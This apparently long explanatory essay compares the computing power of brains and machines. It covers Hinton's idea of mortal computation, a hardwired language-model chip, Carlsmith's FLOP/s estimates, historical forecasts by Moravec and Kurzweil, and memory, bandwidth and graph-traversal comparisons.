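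The drop to 40% measures a transfer from a simulation to a device. A transfer between two devices might go better, because they share physics that the simulation leaves out, or worse, because parameters trained on one may rely on its quirks. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) names manufacturing flaws as an obstacle to using one set of simulated parameters on many devices. It also reports that a rough simulation with added random noise is often enough if the hardware has no serious defects or strong nonlinearities. The noise makes the network less dependent on exact values, so the same weights can work on several devices. Analog hardware therefore doesn't have to be mortal, although a network trained this way can't exploit each device's peculiarities.

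The review also describes stability as one of the biggest challenges for practical use. Temperature changes and mechanical drift alter how a device behaves, so learned parameters can stop working even on the device that learned them.

### What a local learning rule avoids

A learning rule is local if each layer or synapse can update itself using only signals that reach it. The spike-timing rule is an example. Hinton's forward-forward algorithm is a local rule for artificial networks. It replaces backpropagation's backward pass with a second forward pass, so that the network processes both real data and false data, such as an image with the correct label and the same image with a wrong one. Each layer computes its own score,

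$$g = \sum_i y_i^2,$$

and adjusts its weights to raise $g$ for real data and lower it for false data. If $f$ turns negative results into zero, the slope of $g$ with respect to the weight $w_{ij}$ is $2\,y_i\,x_j$. The update needs only the activity on either side of the connection and a signal for how far to raise or lower the layer's score. It doesn't need the weights of later layers, and it still works if the signal passes through some unknown physical process between one layer and the next.

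In *Backpropagation-free Training of Deep Physical Neural Networks* (2023), Momeni and colleagues applied a version of this idea to networks built from waves, which learned to classify vowels and images. They report successful tests with sound, microwaves and light. They present the method as needing no detailed knowledge of the physical layers, but note that the updates still rely on some knowledge of how each layer behaves.

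Another approach, which needs no model, is to nudge one weight, run the network again, and see whether the error falls. Each weight needs its own trial, so for a brain with $10^{14}$ synapses and trials of 10 milliseconds, a single round of updates would take $10^{12}$ seconds, or more than 30,000 years. Some methods nudge all the weights at once, which takes far fewer trials but gives a much noisier estimate of each weight's effect, and brains presumably use something better than either.

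The published version of the review, by Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), concludes that no training method for physical networks has yet matched backpropagation on large models. Hinton says that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. This matters for compute comparisons because efficient operations lose their advantage if learning takes many more of them or produces a worse network. The human brain is evidence that learning without an exact model of the hardware can work on a large scale, but engineers don't yet know how to do it.

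### What makes a computation mortal

A computation is not mortal just because its memory and processing are in the same place. The memory chip with a table of sines was easy to copy, and so is a recent chip that holds an entire language model. In February 2026 the Canadian company Taalas presented the HC1, which has the 8 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. AI Central's *Hardwired* explains that the factory sets the weights permanently, and that one transistor can store four bits and carry out the multiplication that uses them. The chip also has some rewritable memory, which holds the working data for a conversation and small adjustments to the model (The Next Platform, 2026).

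Taalas says that the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for one user, nearly nine times as many as its fastest rival, but AI Central found no independent tests. The main limitation is that nobody can install a different model on the chip. Switching models means making a new chip, which takes about two months, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), a report on the chipmaker AMD's purchase of Taalas that November. Elektroniktidningen's *Hårdkodad AI med galen prestanda* says that a new model requires changes to the chip's metal layers but not a completely new design.

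The factory can print the same weights on any number of chips. The processing is still digital, according to an interview with Taalas's chief executive quoted on Hacker News, so every working chip should compute the same function. That function differs slightly from the original Llama's because Taalas rounded the weights to only 3 or 6 bits each, which it describes as "aggressively quantized" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The rounding is the same on every chip.

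The HC1 therefore has only one of the two properties that separability normally includes. It can't run a different program, but its own program can move to another machine, which is enough to pass on what a network has learned. What a brain has learned can't move this way because the learning took place in one particular brain and depends on details of that brain that nobody has recorded.

*Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence may require mortal computation, partly because of energy use. It states that moving data between a processor and a separate memory chip uses nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic itself, and recommends processing data in the memory. This is a good reason to combine memory and processing but a weak reason to make computation mortal, because the HC1 avoids fetching its weights and they can still be copied.

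Ororbia and Friston also argue that intelligence depends on a struggle to stay in existence. An organism has to repair itself and maintain a boundary with its surroundings to stay alive, and in their view learning is part of this. They describe the struggle using the free energy principle, according to which any system that persists behaves as if it were keeping its sensory inputs from being too surprising, given its internal model of the world.

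This is a different kind of mortality from Hinton's. The hand-tuned circuit described earlier is mortal in his sense because its settings are useless in any other circuit, yet it does nothing to preserve itself. A robot could protect its battery and joints even though its software was backed up. Ororbia and Friston may be right about why animals think as they do, but the need to survive does not explain why one animal's knowledge can't be moved to another.

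More formally, Kleiner calls a computation immortal if it combines operations from some fixed reference set, such as a processor's instruction set, and mortal otherwise. He sees two ways to read Hinton. A mortal computation could be an ordinary computation that no outside programmer knows in full, or it could use properties of the hardware that go beyond what a Turing machine can do.

The first reading fits Hinton's argument, which depends only on unknown differences between devices. Under this reading, mortality is also partly a matter of the time and effort copying takes. An engineer could measure every component of one analog chip and adjust a second chip until its effective weights matched. If each component took a millionth of a second, a billion would take about 17 minutes. Nobody can do the same with a living brain today.

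### Averaging weights and teaching by example

Copies of a digital network can also pool what they learn. Suppose $K$ copies start with the same weights $w$, and each reads different documents. Copy $k$ works out a change $\Delta w_k$, and then every copy applies the average:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta w_k.$$

Copies of a network can combine what they learn by averaging their weights, because a given weight does the same job in every copy. Two networks that trained separately usually can't do this, even on identical chips. If unit 1 detects cats and unit 2 detects dogs in one network, and the roles are reversed in the other, averaging the weights gives two units that each respond partly to both. The copies therefore need a common starting point as well as hardware that runs them identically.

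Brains have to pass on knowledge through behaviour, mainly speech. The closest equivalent in machine learning is distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The two networks can differ in hardware and design because the student doesn't need the teacher's weights.

A teacher network can give its student probabilities for the wrong answers as well as the right one. For each token, a language model might assign a probability to all 32,000 possibilities. In an example from an abstract of one of Hinton's talks, on HN Theater, a teacher shown a picture of a BMW may assign only a one-in-a-billion chance to its being a garbage truck, but that is still far higher than the chance it assigns to a carrot. From many such small probabilities, the student can learn which things resemble one another.

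Hinton estimates that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits of information, according to Stellar Moments. In an interview clip from CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes. If each of a teacher's 32,000 probabilities takes 16 bits, the three channels compare as follows.

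| Message | Size in bits | Messages needed to send $10^{12}$ bits |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 100 | 10 billion |
| A teacher's probabilities for one token | 512,000 | about 2 million |
| One exchange of weight changes | $10^{12}$ | 1 |

Ten billion sentences, at one every five seconds, would take nearly 1,600 years. Hinton has said in lectures that digital sharing is billions of times more efficient than human sharing, though he put the figure at millions in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*.

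These figures compare the size of the messages, but the recipients learn much less than a trillion bits from each exchange. Suppose a copy reads a million tokens before sharing its weight changes. Each token comes from a vocabulary of 32,000 and carries at most 15 bits, so the text contains no more than 15 million bits. The weight changes are determined by the text, the shared starting weights and the learning procedure, so they can't contain more information about the world than the text did. The texts read by 10,000 copies would together contain at most 150 billion bits.

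Sending the text would therefore take fewer bits than sending the weight changes, but copies that receive the weight changes don't have to process the text themselves. With 10,000 copies, each can read one ten-thousandth of the text and still benefit from all of it, although averaging the weight changes may lose some of what a single copy would have learned by reading everything in order.

Speech also conveys knowledge better than the count suggests, because a speaker can choose what the listener most needs to hear and the listener can combine it with what they already know. A cook who hears that the oven runs hot, for example, can adjust every recipe. But this works only for knowledge that people can put into words, which excludes skills such as riding a bicycle.

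### Cost per individual and cost per population

For a compute comparison, the main consequence of copying is that one training run can serve any number of machines. Let $T$ be the computation needed to train a network and $R$ the computation that one copy uses while running. With $N$ copies, the cost per copy is

$$\frac{T}{N} + R.$$

Each brain has to do its own learning, so its total compute is $L + R$, where $L$ doesn't shrink as the population grows. Brains do share the large amount of compute that evolution used to shape the human genome, because every new person inherits it. The genome is immortal in Hinton's sense, unlike what a person learns.

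At Carlsmith's figure of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, a brain would perform about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP over 20 years. Suppose that training a digital network to do the same work took the same amount of computation. Preparing a single worker would then take equal computation either way. For a million workers, each person would still need 20 years, but the digital network would need only one training run. Each copy's share of that run would be $6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, or about ten minutes of computation at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s.

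Counting all 20 years of the brain's computation as learning overstates the compute that learning takes, because a child also uses that computation to see, move and talk. The comparison also assumes that a million copies of one worker are as useful as a million people. People learn different things, and a hospital needs nurses and accountants as well as surgeons. If each copy needs further training $S$ for its own job, the compute per copy becomes $T/N + S + R$, and the digital advantage shrinks as $S$ grows. One network might learn all the jobs, or specialised copies might pool what they learn, but both require extra training too.

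Making new hardware for each model wouldn't necessarily add much to the cost. Elektroniktidningen reports that training a language model costs about 100 times as much as developing a Taalas chip for it. Developing separate chips for ten specialised versions of a model would therefore add about a tenth to the original training cost, plus the cost of manufacturing the chips.

Any comparison that includes learning must therefore account for the number of individuals. If a company wants one machine to do one person's job, training may make up most of the computation. If it wants a million such machines, training may hardly matter, and the computation needed to run each one becomes the figure to compare with a brain.

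## What can a brain's FLOP/s figure refer to?

Comparing a machine's compute with a brain's requires a FLOP/s figure for the brain. For computers, manufacturers publish the maximum FLOP/s that a chip can perform, which describes what the hardware could do with any suitable program. Nobody can load another program into a brain, so it is unclear what the corresponding figure would describe.

### Peak rate and used rate

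Suppose a processor has a peak rate of $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, but its current program keeps the arithmetic units busy only 5% of the time. Its used rate is then $5 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s. The owner can check the peak rate by running a program that only multiplies large matrices and counting the operations completed per second.

Neither rate measures how much computation the job needs. If a better program could do the same job with $10^{11}$ FLOP/s, 98% of the processor's operations are unnecessary.

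For a brain, researchers can estimate only something like the used rate. They estimate how often spikes cross synapses in ordinary life, and then how many FLOP it takes to imitate each event. Assuming that every neuron fires as fast as possible wouldn't give a peak rate that is useful in the way a processor's is, because no program could exploit it. Carlsmith puts the average neuron at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and according to a study he cites, some human cortical neurons can exceed 300. If all neurons fired 300 times per second, 300 to 3,000 times as many spikes would cross synapses. The result would be more like a seizure than faster thought, and the brain almost certainly couldn't supply the energy for it.

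The brain may not have much idle capacity. *Is the mind a program*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a brain only ever needs to run one program, the human mind, and that hardware specialised for its software tends to use less energy. A general-purpose chip contains parts that the current program doesn't need, while idle tissue would burden an animal. Yet people can learn to read and to fly aeroplanes, so the brain can do more than evolution selected it for.

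### Carlsmith's question and his estimates

Carlsmith asked whether the brain provides evidence that a particular number of FLOP/s is enough for any cognitive task a human brain can perform, rather than trying to rate the brain itself. By a task he meant a specified relationship between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. He excluded tasks that depend on the brain's material, including "serving as a good three-pound weight". He also excluded consciousness, unless it consists only of a relationship between inputs and outputs.

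He used four methods. The mechanistic method, on which he relied most, estimates the computation needed to model signalling between cells in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter summary, starts from $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses that each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. This makes $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ spikes through synapses per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP each, the range is

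$$10^{13} \times 1 = 10^{13} \quad\text{to}\quad 10^{15} \times 100 = 10^{17} \text{ FLOP/s}.$$

The same range allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing when each of $10^{11}$ neurons fires. Carlsmith thought learning would probably fit within the range too, though he was unsure.

The functional method takes the computing power that existing computers need to approximate the job of one part of the brain, and scales it up to the whole brain. The communication method estimates computation from how much information moves around the brain.

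The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, a result in physics which says that erasing one bit releases at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy as heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At body temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most

$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21}$$

bits per second. If imitating the brain takes no more than one FLOP per erased bit, this is also an upper bound on the FLOP/s required.

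| Method | Estimate in FLOP/s | A main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ | how much detail a model needs |
| Functional, from the retina | $10^{12}$ to $10^{20}$ | how well the retina represents the rest of the brain |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | $10^{13}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ | how much of the visual cortex's work is classifying images |
| Limit | at most $10^{19}$ to $7 \times 10^{21}$ | how many bits the brain erases for each FLOP needed to imitate it |
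| Communication | below $10^{14}$, or up to $3 \times 10^{17}$ | whether brains balance communication and computation as computers do |

Carlsmith thought $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would probably be enough for the tasks, and this figure is in the middle of the mechanistic range on a logarithmic scale. He saw less than a 10% chance that they require more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s. He warned that these are rough calculations based on unsettled science.

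The limit method comes closest to rating hardware, since its bound on bit erasures holds however the brain uses its energy. But the same bound applies to any 20-watt device at body temperature, even one that does no computing, such as a heating pad.

Carlsmith explained the difference between "enough" and "required" with an analogy. Suppose someone wants to build a brick bridge over a river and knows of only one existing bridge. If that bridge is brick, they can count its bricks. If it is steel, they can work out how many bricks would do the same job. They might conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a cleverer design could need far fewer. Asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge makes little sense until they say what they want to know.

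### Four meanings of "equivalent"

In an appendix, Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" into four groups.

- Task performance: the fewest FLOP/s with which any program could do what the brain can do.
- Brain-likeness: the fewest with which a program could do it in a way that resembles the brain's.
- Findability: the fewest for a program that some particular process could produce, such as human engineering or a search like evolution.
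- Computer analogies: a brain's counterpart to some measure of a computer's speed.

He checks them with a test suggested by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A good definition of the brain's FLOP/s should, when applied to a computer, give the number of FLOP/s the computer actually performs.

Task performance can fail this test. The processor at 5% use performs $5 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s, but its job needs only $10^{11}$. The FLOP/s needed to match a brain's task performance depends on the best algorithm that could exist, and studying brains provides only indirect evidence about that. Christiano expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks that use most of its resources. If so, the two numbers would be closer together, but Carlsmith did not investigate this.

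It is unclear how much detail a simulation must copy to count as brain-like. Carlsmith gives the example of an old processor, the MOS 6502, running the video game Donkey Kong. A simulation could copy every transistor, copy only the logic gates, or replace the adding circuit with a different one that returns the same sums. All three simulations would run the game, but they would use different numbers of FLOP, and none is the single correct account of how the chip runs it. Simulating a modern graphics processor's transistors would take many more FLOP/s than the chip itself performs.

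The same problem arises for brains. Rosa Cao told Carlsmith that she did not believe in a privileged description of the brain's computations. One set of estimates for simulating a brain ranges from $10^{15}$ to $10^{43}$ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail.

A modeller can specify what the figure refers to by choosing a level of detail. Carlsmith chose a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the role its counterpart plays in the brain. He then gave probabilities for the minimum FLOP/s such a model would need.

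| FLOP/s needed | Probability |
|---|---|
| below $10^{13}$ | 15% |
| $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ | 30% |
| $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ | 30% |
| $10^{17}$ to $10^{21}$ | 20% |
| above $10^{21}$ | 5% |

The median is around $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's headline figure, but the two numbers are estimates of different quantities. A program that ignores individual neurons might need much less compute. Carlsmith admits that his choice of model is somewhat arbitrary.

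Findability is the most useful meaning for forecasting AI. Carlsmith's preferred version is the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to match the brain will use. But this number depends on engineers as much as on brains, so a better training method could lower it even if brains stayed the same.

### Looking for the brain's rating

The computer analogies are the most direct attempt to find a counterpart to a chip's FLOP/s rating. Carlsmith argues that they either turn into one of the other meanings or raise new questions.

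One could count the brain's operations per second, but the count depends on what qualifies as an operation. Ion channels open and close far more often than spikes cross synapses, and proteins interact more often still. To convert any of these counts to FLOP/s, one must work out how many FLOP it takes to imitate each event and whether imitating those events is enough. This makes the approach a version of the mechanistic method, with the same problem of choosing a level of detail.

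The figure could also refer only to the arithmetic that the brain literally performs. A neuron arguably adds when the voltages from two synapses combine. But many of its processes don't correspond to a single addition or multiplication, so a simulator would need several FLOP for each. Leaving these processes out would make the figure useless for judging what hardware a machine needs, and including them would mean counting the FLOP needed to simulate them, as the mechanistic method does.

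Carlsmith finds a third analogy more promising, and it corresponds to peak rate. Let $P$ be the set of useful tasks that an arbitrarily skilled programmer could make a machine perform, and let $F(t)$ be the fewest FLOP/s with which any program could perform task $t$. The machine's capacity is then

$$C = \max_{t \in P} F(t).$$

For the processor at 5% use, $F$ is $10^{11}$ for the current job. But $P$ also contains jobs that need the processor's full capacity, so $C$ is $10^{14}$, as Christiano's test requires, and no longer depends on the quality of the current program.

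Applying this definition to a brain requires deciding what counts as programming it. If only speech, reading and practice count, $P$ contains whatever a person could learn with unlimited time and perfect teachers, so the brain's own learning mechanisms limit $C$. If programmers may also adjust the brain directly, $P$ grows, and $C$ may rise but cannot fall. If they may rearrange every atom, $C$ describes the best computer anyone could build from the same material rather than the brain itself.

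Carlsmith would rule out interventions that turn the brain into a fundamentally different device, or that use variables the brain doesn't already use to store or process information. He thinks a reasonably precise rule may be possible but did not try to write one. It would require separating the brain's hardware from its software, which he says is hard. Setting a synapse's strength looks like loading a program. It is less clear whether growing a new synapse or changing the number of ion channels in a dendrite does, although brains do all three as they learn. The missing divide affects a brain's FLOP/s figure most here, because the peak rate is undefined until someone chooses a boundary between hardware and software, and the brain has no built-in one.

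Some machines have a milder version of the problem. Carlsmith says in a note that neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the structure of nervous systems, complicates the traditional distinction between hardware and software. A neuromorphic chip may hold its weights in the same circuits that process signals, so setting the weights changes how the circuits respond. He does not think this affects his broader point that computing power is not enough without the right software.

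The Taalas chip described earlier, which has a language model built into its circuits, is a simpler example. It performs about $2.7 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second (8 billion weights × 2 operations per weight per token × 17,000 tokens per second). A graphics processor with a similar rating could also compute weather forecasts, but the Taalas chip can run only its built-in model. Its figure is still well defined because its designers know which circuits multiply and add. A brain has no general-purpose rating and no designer's specification.

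### Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts

The best-known forecasts based on brain figures treated hardware and software as separate problems. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, which he compared to computer vision programs that detect edges and motion. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated about 100 instructions per detection, a million detections at a time, and ten repetitions per second:

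$$100 \times 10^6 \times 10 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}.$$

Moravec's figures refer to task performance. His chart rates animals and machines by the "smallest general-purpose computer needed to mimic their behavior". He put the whole brain at $10^{14}$ because it is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Scaling by size instead of neuron count made a difference, since an earlier extrapolation by neuron count had given $10^{13}$, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

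In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the required hardware in the 2020s. He argued separately that AI software tends to improve at the same pace as researchers get faster computers. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson called this hypothesis provocative and hopeful, but criticised Moravec for not responding to possible objections. Carlsmith quotes Moravec's reply: "under current circumstances, I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI". In *Rise of the Robots*, however, Moravec expected machines with $10^{14}$ instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050, decades after his date for the hardware.

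The software objection was already familiar. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), from John McCarthy's files, expressed doubt that existing AI ideas would be enough even with a billion times the processing power. It also suggested that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a separate forecast for software. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), he argued that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year and that models of the brain followed closely behind the data. He therefore expected both hardware and software by 2029, and repeated that date in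 an interview with O'Keefe, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013). AI Impacts objects that he never compared the speed of software and hardware progress, so it is unclear why the software should arrive in time.

These forecasts also assume that hardware and software make separate contributions to a brain's abilities. In an AI Impacts framework that Carlsmith finds helpful, different combinations of the two can produce the same performance, and the brain is described as human-level hardware with "evolution level" software. As a rough illustration, suppose performance is the product of hardware $H$, in FLOP/s, and software efficiency $S$. A brain could then have $H = 10^{15}$ and $S = 1$, or $H = 10^{17}$ and $S = 0.01$. A test program can measure $H$ separately on a computer, but we can infer only the product from a brain's abilities, so any split between $H$ and $S$ depends on a choice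 of model.

### Which uses need a divide

In Carlsmith's main claim, saying that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough means that some program could match the brain's performance on a computer of that speed. The claim doesn't require the brain to have a hardware-software divide, because only the computer must be able to run different programs. If the brain depends on unexpected chemical details, the estimate may be too low, but the claim still makes sense.

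The FLOP/s needed to run a specified brain model is also a meaningful figure. It requires scale separation, but not the ability to move a program into or out of the brain.

Forecasts of AI are less secure. A brain figure can suggest how large a network might need to be, and Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimates to study how much computation training one might take. Estimating the computation and data needed for training replaces some of Moravec's and Kurzweil's separate guesswork about software. But the forecast still assumes that the programs engineers find will need roughly as many FLOP/s as imitating the brain would, and they could need far more or far fewer.

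A FLOP/s figure for the brain assumes a hardware-software divide when someone treats it as capacity that could be reassigned to other work. Kurzweil put the combined power of all human brains at $10^{26}$ calculations per second, or roughly $10^{16}$ per person, and compared it with the computing power that factories would produce each year. The owner of a million idle processors can assign them all to a new problem by loading the same program onto each, but a million accountants would each need long training before they could work as protein chemists.

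## How do memory and data movement change the comparison?

Carlsmith assumed that memory and bandwidth would always be sufficient, although he wrote that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling. Without his assumption, matching a brain takes thousands of times as much hardware, mostly because the machine has to store so many weights.

A FLOP/s figure needs some limit on memory, because memory can replace arithmetic. With enough memory, a machine could store the right output for every possible input and calculate almost nothing. Carlsmith excluded such look-up tables as unrealistic, but brains may replace some arithmetic with memory in a less extreme way. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, notes from an interview for Carlsmith's report, Marblestone suggests that much of the brain's hardware might store memories and look them up. If so, an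 estimate that ignores memory would leave out much of what the brain does.

### Counting graphics processors

Carlsmith's figures can be used to estimate how many V100s would match a brain in memory as well as in arithmetic. A V100 performs about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, reads about $10^{12}$ bytes per second from its memory, and holds about $3 \times 10^{10}$ bytes. He estimates that the brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, which together receive $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ spikes per second. The comparison here assumes that each synaptic weight takes one byte.

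At one FLOP per spike, the arithmetic takes $10^{13}/10^{14} = 0.1$ to $10^{15}/10^{14} = 10$ V100s. But the machine must also fetch a weight each time a spike arrives, which takes 10 to 1,000 V100s at one byte per spike. Storing all the weights takes 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, a range Carlsmith also gives.

Newer chips are needed in smaller numbers but have the same imbalance. According to Nvidia's specifications, its Rubin GPU, formally launched in January 2026, has about $4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, $2.2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes per second of memory bandwidth and $2.88 \times 10^{11}$ bytes of memory.

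| Requirement | V100s | Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, at one FLOP per spike | 0.1 to 10 | 0.0025 to 0.25 |
| Weight reads, at one byte per spike | 10 to 1,000 | 0.5 to 45 |
| Storage, at one byte per synapse | 3,000 to 30,000 | 350 to 3,500 |

Even at the top of the range, a quarter of one Rubin could do the arithmetic, but storing the weights would take hundreds or thousands of Rubins. This gap is wider than it was for the V100 because arithmetic speed grew about 40-fold between the two chips, while bandwidth grew 22-fold and memory capacity less than 10-fold.

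Storage requires more chips than bandwidth or FLOP/s because each synapse, on Carlsmith's figures, receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds. A V100 can read its entire memory about 33 times per second. A cluster of 3,300 V100s, large enough to store $10^{14}$ weights, would therefore have about 33 times the bandwidth needed for one spike per synapse per second. Processing spikes at that rate would use about 0.03% of the cluster's FLOP/s.

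The Taalas chip described earlier has the same problem. It never fetches its weights from a separate memory, but it still has to store them. Each chip holds 8 billion weights, so storing one weight per synapse in a brain would take 12,500 to 125,000 chips. At 17,000 tokens per second, the chip uses each weight 17,000 times per second. A brain-like workload would leave nearly all of this speed unused.

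An engineer could move the weights from GPU memory to slower, cheaper solid-state drives. Suppose each drive stores 30 terabytes and reads 10 gigabytes per second. Between 4 and 34 drives could hold the weights, but it would take 1,000 to 100,000 drives to provide enough bandwidth to read a byte for every spike. The number of machines therefore depends on how the designer combines fast and slow memory.

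One byte per synapse may also be too little. The strength alone takes about half a byte at the 4.1 bits that Samavat and colleagues measured, but a simulator must also store where each connection goes. Listing targets anywhere in the brain takes roughly 28 bits per connection, which brings the total to about 4 bytes. If all the targets are nearby, the total is a little over 1 byte. Short-term plasticity adds more, since the Tsodyks–Markram model needs seven numbers per synapse, three of which change with each spike. At one byte per number, the machine would read seven bytes and write three back for every spike at a synapse.

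The bandwidth figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if every byte a chip fetches is useful. A V100 fetches at least 32 bytes from its memory at a time. If the weights for one spike are scattered, the chip may use only one byte of each fetch, and the number of V100s needed for weight reads rises to between 320 and 32,000. A programmer can avoid some of this waste by storing each neuron's outgoing connections together, though this works less well when the connections are spread over thousands of chips.

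Supercomputers can run much more slowly when they work with irregular data. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) reports that the fastest machine in June, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaflop/s (about $2.2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s) on HPL, a benchmark based on dense systems of equations. On HPCG, which uses sparse equations and needs far more data per operation, it also ranked first but reached only 0.022 exaflop/s, or 1% as much. A simulation of spiking neurons also has sparse connections and does little arithmetic with each number it fetches, although HPCG isn't itself a brain simulation.

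### Signals sent and weights read

Paul Christiano's estimates, which Carlsmith includes in his report, seem to support the opposite conclusion. By those estimates, a single V100 GPU has more communication capacity than a whole brain.

In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, Christiano estimated how much data the brain moves, starting with the information in a spike. If a neuron fires about once per second and the timing matters to the nearest millisecond, each spike picks out one of 1,000 moments, which takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits. Precision to the microsecond would only double the number of bits. From this and estimates of the total length of axons and dendrites, he put long-distance communication at about $10^9$ bytes per second. For short distances, where each neuron can reach about 10 million others, he estimated $10^{11}$ bytes per second.

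A V100 exchanges about $3 \times 10^{11}$ bytes per second with other chips and $10^{12}$ with its own memory. On these figures, it has 300 times the brain's long-distance bandwidth and 10 times the brain's short-distance bandwidth.

Christiano's estimates count signals sent, whereas a GPU uses much of its bandwidth to read weights, which a brain never moves. A spike carries about 10 bits, but if it reaches 1,000 synapses, a simulator has to fetch 1,000 weights, or 8,000 bits. With $10^{11}$ neurons firing once per second, the signals total roughly $10^{11}$ bytes per second and the weight reads total roughly $10^{14}$. The V100 has 10 times the bandwidth needed to send the signals, but a hundredth of the bandwidth needed to read the weights.

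Christiano considered the weights when he decided which bandwidths to compare. He matched a V100's memory to the information stored in the synapses that short-distance connections can reach. Ten million neurons with 1,000 synapses each would hold $10^{10}$ bytes, close to the V100's $3 \times 10^{10}$. However, only the V100 has to move its stored data to a separate processor.

He also mentioned "larger amounts" of communication over very short distances, without estimating them, and noted that communication and computation are hard to tell apart at that scale. This short-range communication includes a synapse's use of its own weight. His comparison therefore leaves out the traffic that the brain avoids by keeping memory and computation in the same place. It still gives a useful minimum, because any simulation that tracks spikes has to send them.

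Christiano used the brain's communication bandwidth to estimate its computing capacity. He argued that if two computers are comparable in one respect and we know nothing else about them, our best guess is that they are comparable in other respects too. On his bandwidth figures, this suggests that the brain's computing capacity is comparable to a V100's or smaller. Carlsmith gave the argument little weight and pointed out that memory and power complicate it. The result depends heavily on which quantity one chooses to match.

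| Quantity matched | V100s needed | Their combined FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Long-distance signals | 0.003 | $3 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Power (20 watts against 300) | 0.07 | $7 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Short-distance signals | 0.1 | $10^{13}$ |
| Weight reads | 10 to 1,000 | $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ |
| Storage | 3,000 to 30,000 | $3 \times 10^{17}$ to $3 \times 10^{18}$ |

The answers differ by a factor of up to ten million. A brain has far more memory relative to its power and signalling than a V100 does, so matching a brain on one of these quantities is a poor guide to matching it on the others.

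### Traversed edges per second

Another way to measure communication is to count how many connections in a network a machine can follow each second. The Graph500 benchmark does this for supercomputers. The machine builds a large random graph, which is a set of points joined by links called edges. It then starts from one point and finds all the points it can reach, working outward one edge at a time. The score is in traversed edges per second (TEPS).

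A brain can't run this benchmark, but AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) treats neurons as points and synapses as edges, so each spike through a synapse counts as traversing one edge. With 1.8 to 3.2 × $10^{14}$ synapses and an average of roughly 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain performs between $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ and $6.4 \times 10^{14}$ traversed edges per second (TEPS). The fastest computer on the benchmark in late 2014, IBM's Sequoia, reached $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ TEPS.

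Computers have since moved well into AI Impacts' range for the brain. An official Graph500 list shows the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about $2 \times 10^{14}$ TEPS. NVIDIA later reported a record of $4.1 \times 10^{14}$ TEPS using 8,192 of its H100 GPUs, or about $5 \times 10^{10}$ per GPU. At that rate, matching AI Impacts' range would take about 360 to 12,800 H100s. Storing $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ one-byte weights would take a similar number, 1,250 to 12,500, because each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

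These TEPS scores do not show that the machines could simulate a brain. NVIDIA's graph had 2.2 trillion points, over 20 times as many as the brain has neurons, but only 35 trillion edges, about a fifth to a ninth of AI Impacts' count of synapses. The benchmark also only requires a machine to find which points it can reach, without applying a different weight at every edge or delivering each signal at the right millisecond. On the other hand, many of the brain's connections are local, which should make them easier to follow than links in a random graph.

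IBM's work on Sequoia suggests a large gap between benchmark and simulation performance. In 2012, its researchers simulated a network of simple spiking neurons with $1.37 \times 10^{14}$ synapses, and each simulated second took 1,542 seconds. Even if every synapse received ten spikes per simulated second, Sequoia delivered only about $9 \times 10^{11}$ spikes through synapses per second of real time, or 4% of its TEPS score. Some of the running time went to updating more than 500 billion neurons, so communication wasn't the only cause of the gap.

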